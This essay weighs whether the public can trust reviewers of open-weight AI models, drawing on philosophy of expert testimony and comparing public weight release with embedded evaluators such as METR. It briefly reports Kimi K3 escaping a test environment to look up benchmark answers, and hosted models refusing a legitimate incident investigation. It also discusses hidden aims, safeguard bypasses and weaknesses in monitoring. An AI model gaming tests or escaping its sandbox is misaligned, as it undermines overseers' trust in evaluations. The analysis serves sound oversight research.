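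Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its conclusion deserves some caution. But anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it, while outsiders can check the Claude results only as far as Anthropic allows.

Nvidia set out the opposing view on the day Amodei's statement appeared, in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the announcement of its new alliance. The announcement accepts that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but argues that closed models carry such risks too. It asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to combine openness with strict evaluation and "rapid remediation". The members' contributions include digitally signed patches for open-source software and a safe file format for weights. These protect the software around a model, but would do little to change a disposition of the model itself.

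Nvidia's main example was the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Anthropic's commercial models Opus and Fable refused the work, according to Fortune (2026), and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

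Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an attack, but it did not present this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Developers of closed models could meet part of the need for such a model by giving verified investigators fewer restrictions, but the investigators would still have to send them the sensitive data.

There is little evidence yet that GLM-5.3 has caused serious harm. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to it. This counts somewhat against the more alarming predictions, but as with hidden aims, a lack of reports does not rule out the problem. Attackers have no reason to announce which model they used. Even with a log of the whole attack, Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind it when it first disclosed the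 break-in.

The risk of misuse makes it hard for reviewers to decide when to publish a flaw. Someone who finds a flaw in software can wait for the patch, but a phrase that makes an open-weight model misbehave will work on every existing copy for as long as people run them. If the reviewer publishes the phrase, attackers can use it, and if not, people go on trusting a model that the reviewer knows to be unsafe. One compromise is to announce that the flaw exists and give the phrase only to the developer and a few trusted testers, but then most people can't check the claim themselves.

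The case for open publication is stronger for many alignment flaws than for jailbreaks, because these flaws do harm without an attacker. If a model flatters its users or conceals its own mistakes, publishing the evidence gives attackers little and helps users decide whether to keep using the model.

### Examining a model before release

Nobody can recall published weights, so developers have the most to gain from finding flaws before release. Constantin reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

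The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, but without them K3.1 Pro would have beaten the best score Moonshot had measured for a rival open model. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Constantin does not link that episode to the cuts, so outside reviewers should not be credited with them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats careful selection of training data as a way to make open models harder to retrain for harmful purposes. It also recommends that developers assess the harm a model could do after malicious retraining, not just as published. Neither measure deals with an aim that nobody knows about. To choose which data to delete, a developer has to know what it wants to limit, as it does when it deletes texts about hacking.

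Staged release gives people time to look for flaws before the weights are published. The developer first gives some outsiders access, or offers the model only through an API, and publishes the weights later. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. In August 2026, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Selected partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

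Moonshot also left gaps between launching its models and publishing the weights, and all three were short.

| Model | Launch (2026) | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Due by 27 July | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 25 August | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days |

Some outside testing can be done before a model's weights are released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published while the weights were still due, but it covered hacking and not hidden aims. For GLM-5.3, CAISI's assessment came out 23 days after the weights and Anthropic's came out 35 days after, too late to stop the release if either had found a reason to. An alignment audit could easily take longer, because experts would need time just to read the flagged transcripts.

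The kind of access matters as much as the time. Maier (2026) observed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until it published the weights. Until then, customers had only black-box access. A developer could instead give a few auditors white-box access to the weights on secure computers before publication, while it could still retrain the model and delete the flawed version.

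This arrangement gives up some of what the many-eyes argument promises, because a few people chosen by the developer are unlikely to search in as many ways as the public would. Public release lets everyone else search too, but by then the developer can no longer recall the model. A developer could reduce the problem by choosing auditors who use different methods and have no financial ties to the developer, and by giving them months rather than days. That would be expensive for a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks.

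A delay also does little good unless some finding would stop the release. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, and Anthropic's researchers still got past the safeguards with simple techniques. Amodei's proposed mandatory tests could set a standard that every capable model must meet before release. He acknowledges that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, since these threaten it too.

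## Whether the public can rely on reviewers it cannot check

Even if every capable model had to pass tests before release, nearly everyone would learn the results secondhand, from a news report, an official notice or a friend. The Reliance premise holds only if people can find out what the reviewers concluded and have good reason to believe the reviewers over the developer.

### Depending on experts

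A person can rationally believe an expert without seeing the evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) pointed out that he believed smoking causes lung cancer, and many other things, without having the evidence himself. He had good reasons to believe that somebody else had good reasons. He thought this was enough, even when a layperson could not follow the expert's reasoning. He argued that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

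Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, and many of them would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. An audit of a language model involves fewer people, but an auditor who uses Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders also relies on work they probably haven't checked.

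A developer's staff usually know more about a model than anyone else, so on expertise alone the public should defer to them rather than to outside reviewers. Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer if an expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues, and the case for outside reviewers rests on exceptions of this kind. He adds that such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test one another's arguments rather than judge motives. Publishing the weights lets more experts do this. An engineer at Moonshot and a critic at a university can run the same weights, and the outcome of a dispute between them need not depend on which is more honest.

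The public still has to work out who the experts are. Hardwig thought that a layperson who asked good questions could expose only the more obvious quacks. Asking a second expert about the first can help, but then the layperson has to trust the second. He concluded that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson should suspend belief or accept that their choice has no rational basis. The public may often be in this position when judging whether a model has hidden aims, since researchers as well informed as Cammarata and Nanda disagree about how much of a model anyone can interpret.

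### How a novice can choose

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was more hopeful. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two experts disagree: their arguments, the opinions of other experts, their qualifications, their interests and their track records. A novice could use this evidence if, for example, a university group reported that a popular open-weight model conceals its mistakes and the developer denied it.

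Most of the arguments will rest on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't judge, such as a claim about which neurons fire. A newspaper reader may notice that the developer never answers the group's main points. Goldman accepts this as a weak sign of who knows more, though he warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice in debating. Some evidence about a released model is easier to follow. If the group publishes a prompt that makes the model conceal a mistake, anyone who can run the model can try the prompt and show others the reply.

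Counting the experts on each side is riskier than it looks. Let *H* be the claim that the model has no serious flaw. If auditor X reports that *H* is true, a novice should multiply the odds of *H* by

P(X reports *H*, if *H* is true) / P(X reports *H*, if *H* is false)

If auditor Y then reports the same thing, the novice should multiply the odds again by

P(Y agrees with X, if *H* is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if *H* is false)

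Goldman showed that if Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's report adds nothing. His extreme case is a guru with slavish followers. Among auditors, a more likely case is several teams running the same tool. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious flaw, and that an auditor passes 90% of sound models and 50% of flawed ones. One clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw to about 12%. A second clean audit by an equally accurate, independent team lowers it to about 7%, but if that team only repeats the first team's procedure, the chance stays at about 12%.

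In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions which depend on one another can still add evidence. One possible reason is that followers choose whom to follow. If ten careful laboratories compared several audit tools and all adopted the same one, their choice would be some evidence that the tool works.

Goldman treats qualifications as another form of agreement among experts, since established members of a field decide who gets them. Qualifications help less in alignment than in medicine, because there is no recognised licence for auditing a model's aims. Reviewers' interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by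 drug companies. Companies may choose to fund research on their most promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove dishonesty. But a reader should give less weight to a favourable result from a sponsor that rarely publishes unfavourable ones. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot. Goldman warns that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate how much their evidence proves, and alignment researchers might do this too.

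He thought track records might be the best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's claim today may be able to judge it later. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. Alignment claims are rarely so easy to settle, because a hidden aim may go unnoticed for as long as people use the model. Audit games offer a partial substitute, because the organisers reveal the behaviours they planted when the game ends, and anyone can then see which teams found them. If an auditor has found 30 of 50 planted behaviours and has rarely reported one in a model that had none, a novice can understand that record, although it may not predict how well the auditor would find aims that nobody planted.

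*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices can't settle an expert dispute by studying the subject, and doubts that they can reliably reach a better-justified judgement about it. If that doubt is right, most people would do better to rely on institutions that select competent, disinterested reviewers than to rank the reviewers themselves.

### Openness and trust

Onora O'Neill (2002) questioned some people's expectation that openness will create trust without the public having to choose experts. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, she observed that British institutions had published far more about themselves in the same years that people reported trusting them less. She doubted that the polls showed a real loss of trust, since people kept using the services they claimed to mistrust. Still, publication had not produced the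 confidence its supporters expected.

O'Neill argued that transparency removes secrecy, but that deception is the real threat to trust. Publishing a model's weights shows which numbers are in the file, but the developer can still mislead people about the training data or its own test results. Publicity can even make people less honest. O'Neill noted that people who know the public will read their words may massage the truth or write reports too bland to be informative. A developer that expected to publish its internal test notes might record fewer doubts in them.

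In *Transparency is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen worries more about what public scrutiny does to honest experts. If they have to justify every decision to the public, they may act only on reasons the public can follow, and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise. For example, an auditor might drop a well-founded but technical suspicion and instead run a test that gives a simple percentage.

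O'Neill thought people place trust well when they can trace a claim to a particular source and check that source's honesty and reliability. Reading more copies of the same newspaper doesn't help them check its claims. By this standard, a named auditor who explains what they tried and answers questions gives most people more reason for trust than the ability to download a model's 2.8 trillion weights.

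Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) applies similar doubts to algorithms and sets out ten limits of transparency. One is that people can see inside a system without understanding it. Google's engineers had complete access to a photo-tagging system that labelled Black people as gorillas, yet could not say precisely where the fault lay. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret information themselves, and exposure may change nothing if an organisation is powerful enough to ignore it. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system, including the people and institutions that run it as well as its code.

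Released weights avoid some of these problems. Ananny and Crawford argue that people learn about complex systems by experimenting with them, and researchers can alter a downloaded model and watch what happens. Ananny and Crawford also warn that a disclosure shows a changing system at only one moment, but a downloaded file stays the same. Still, only people with the skill and hardware to experiment benefit directly. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) state in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?* that there is no algorithmic accountability "without a critical audience". For a released model, that audience is a small group of specialists, and everyone else depends on what they report.

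### What silence proves

For most released models, specialists have published nothing about hidden aims. Hardwig argued that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, which helps explain why this absence of reports is weaker evidence than a clean audit. An auditor who publishes a clean result can be the end of that chain, but if nobody has published anything, each person may be relying on a reviewer who does not exist, as many users of OpenSSL did before Heartbleed.

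Publishing a model's weights lets anyone check the model, but it doesn't guarantee that someone has. People who infer that a model has been checked because anyone could check it are assuming that someone was certain to do so.

To see what that mistake costs, recall that if a model has a chance *p* of a serious flaw before anyone looks, and reviewers would expose the flaw with probability *d*, silence leaves a chance of

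*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, so *p* is 20%. If there is a 30% chance that someone examines a flawed model, a 50% chance that they detect the flaw and a 90% chance that they report it, *d* is 13.5%. Reviewers then expose 27 of the 200 flawed models. That leaves 973 models with no reported flaw, of which 173, or about 18%, are flawed. The table compares this with two other cases.

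| Case | Examined | Detected | Reported | *d* | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people look | 30% | 50% | 90% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Someone certainly looks | 100% | 50% | 90% | 45% | 12% |
| Every stage works well | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% | 6% |

Someone who assumes a model has been reviewed because anyone could review it will rely on the second row when the first applies. If they also assume that competent reviewers nearly always find flaws, they will put the chance of a flaw at about 6%, when it is three times as high.

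These percentages are illustrative, not measured. The formula assumes that each stage's figure is the chance of success once the earlier stages have succeeded, that every report reaches the public, and that reviewers never accuse a sound model. If reviewers wrongly accused 10% of sound models, silence in the first case would leave a higher chance of a flaw, about 19%. If they accused sound models as often as flawed ones, silence would provide no information about whether a model was flawed.

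The formula also covers only one period of scrutiny, and a second or third year of silence may reassure us much less than the first. Suppose there are two equally common types of flaw, and each year's reviewers would expose 90% of one type and none of the other. They would expose 45% of flaws in the first year, and silence would lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to 12%. After three silent years the chance would still be about 11%, because nearly all the remaining risk would come from flaws that these reviewers can't find. If every flaw instead had an independent 45% chance of exposure each year, three years of silence would lower the chance of a flaw to 4%.

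Reviewers could register audits in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that the public could tell when a result was missing. For example, a laboratory could announce that it would examine a model for concealed mistakes and publish the result by March. If no result appeared, people could ask what had happened.

### The best case for openness

When others have reason to dispute a developer's specific claim, released weights also let them do so without the developer's permission. CAISI, for instance, needed no agreement with DeepSeek to dispute DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro. Tse and colleagues expect release to bring in civil society groups and regulators as well as researchers, although some of the team work for Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, and their paper does not measure how many such groups take part.

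This freedom can benefit people who never read an audit. If a developer claims that its model gives the same political answers in every language, rival companies and governments have a motive to prove it wrong, and the test is easy to run. If nobody refutes the claim, that is fairly good evidence that it is roughly true. A claim that the model has no hidden aim is much harder to test, so the lack of a refutation is weaker evidence for it.

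Outsiders can also repeat a disputed result, as they did with Perplexity's retrained model. With a closed model, a dispute may become impossible to settle once the company changes or withdraws that version. But being able to repeat a test does not mean that anyone will. Hardwig observed that scientists repeat an experiment only when it is important and something about it seems fishy. A surprising accusation against a popular model may meet both conditions, but an audit that finds no problems usually seems unremarkable, so a mistaken one could go uncorrected for years.

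The prospect of inspection may also make developers more careful. The little direct evidence for AI models is mixed. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for security checks, though perhaps because it could not withdraw the weights once released. Meta knew that outsiders would test Llama 4 Maverick, yet it advertised a score from a version it had not released.

Research on corruption suggests that the kind of inspection matters. The economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. In some, he raised the chance of a government audit from about 4% to 100%, and the share of spending unaccounted for fell by about 8 percentage points. Encouraging more villagers to attend project meetings had little effect on average. Auditing road spending is very different from examining language models, but the experiment gives some reason to expect more from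 a guaranteed audit than from a general invitation to look.

### A signal that also makes money

People might take release itself as a sign of confidence, on the theory that a developer with something to hide would keep its weights private. For the signal to be credible, release must be worthwhile for a developer with a sound model and a bad bet for one that knows its model is flawed. Let *g* be what the developer gains by releasing the weights, and *L* what it would lose if somebody exposed the flaw. A developer that knows about the flaw and cares only about money will still release whenever

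*g* > *dL*

Suppose *g* is $10 million and *L* is $50 million. If *d* is 13.5%, as in the first row of the table, the expected loss is $6.75 million, so the developer releases the flawed model. If *d* is 72.9%, the expected loss is about $36 million, so the developer does better to hold the model back. Release is therefore a good signal only if scrutiny is already strong, and using it in place of evidence of scrutiny is circular.

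Commercial benefits weaken the signal by raising *g*. A developer may publish weights to win users from a rival or to sell services around the model, and those reasons apply whether or not the model is sound. If 90% of developers with sound models would release them, and 80% of those with flawed models would too, a release lowers the estimated chance of a flaw only from 20% to about 18%.

A developer may also be sincerely confident because it is unaware of the flaw. Keeping weights private is not good evidence of a hidden aim either, since a company may want to protect its income or fear that people will misuse the model.

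### Reviewers inside the company

Some developers of closed models offer the public a different kind of assurance by giving a few chosen evaluators much deeper access than a download provides. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

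Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report for InternetUA, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The report compares the arrangement to the examiners that banking regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and state publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

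The table compares this arrangement with public release.

| | Public release of weights | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers see | The final weights, usually without the training data or internal test results | Much of what Anthropic's own risk staff see |
| Who picks them | They pick themselves | Anthropic |
| Who can redact | Nobody | Anthropic, in set categories |
| Who can repeat the work | Anyone with the method, skill and hardware | Only people with similar access |

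Evaluators chosen by a developer can examine things that downloadable weights do not contain. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. According to METR, one of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A complete copy of Claude's weights would not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

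But the evaluators depend on the company they assess. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Those rules exclude some conflicts, but not friendships or the fear of losing access. The comparison with bank examiners is also generous to the evaluators, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its regulator.

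METR's published work gives some evidence that it is independent of Anthropic. METR publicly reported finding vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and a reviewer that only wanted to please the company would have been tempted to keep them quiet. The evidence is modest, because finding such weaknesses also helps Anthropic fix them.

A company could still redact the evidence that matters most. If it withheld examples of its monitoring failing, people who read only the public report would be too reassured, and only reviewers with privileged access would know about the failures.

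METR tries to make such gaps visible. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. METR (2026) also published both its original and its updated review, each with an appendix on how it reached its conclusions. In the Frontier Risk Report, it stated that, except where noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. Readers can use these statements to judge METR's candour, as O'Neill recommends, but they can't examine the missing evidence.

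The public also cannot repeat the reviewers' work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, and it hosts most of the open models that outsiders test.

### Using both

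A developer of open-weight models could use both approaches. Chosen evaluators would examine the model and its training records before release, and the public would examine the weights afterwards. OpenAI did a limited version of this with gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. METR reviewed the methodology behind the company's safety work on the model and later published a summary, and anyone could download the weights.

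The earlier figures give a rough idea of how much the chosen evaluators and public scrutiny each contribute. Suppose the evaluators certainly look, have a 50% chance of detecting a flaw and a 90% chance of reporting it if they do. If they report nothing, a 20% chance of a flaw falls to about 12%. If public scrutiny, with an independent 13.5% chance of exposing the flaw, also finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 11%, so most of the improvement comes from knowing that somebody has looked.

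Public release would still give evaluators more reason to be careful, which this sum leaves out, because they would know that outsiders could repeat their tests. A rival who suspected them of going easy on the developer could check. For this to work, evaluators would have to publish their methods and what they searched for, even when they found nothing. Developers could also let someone else choose the evaluators, for example by paying into a common fund whose managers assign them. That would answer part of SE Gyges's objection, though the managers would need to be independent too.

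Outsiders can't repeat an audit of a closed model, but they can test the auditor. An evaluator could run its methods on open-weight models, some of which an independent group had given hidden aims, and publish how often it was right. Other teams could download the same models and check the score. The public could then judge the evaluator by the kind of track record Goldman recommends, even though it will never see the evaluator's evidence about Claude or GPT-6 Astra.
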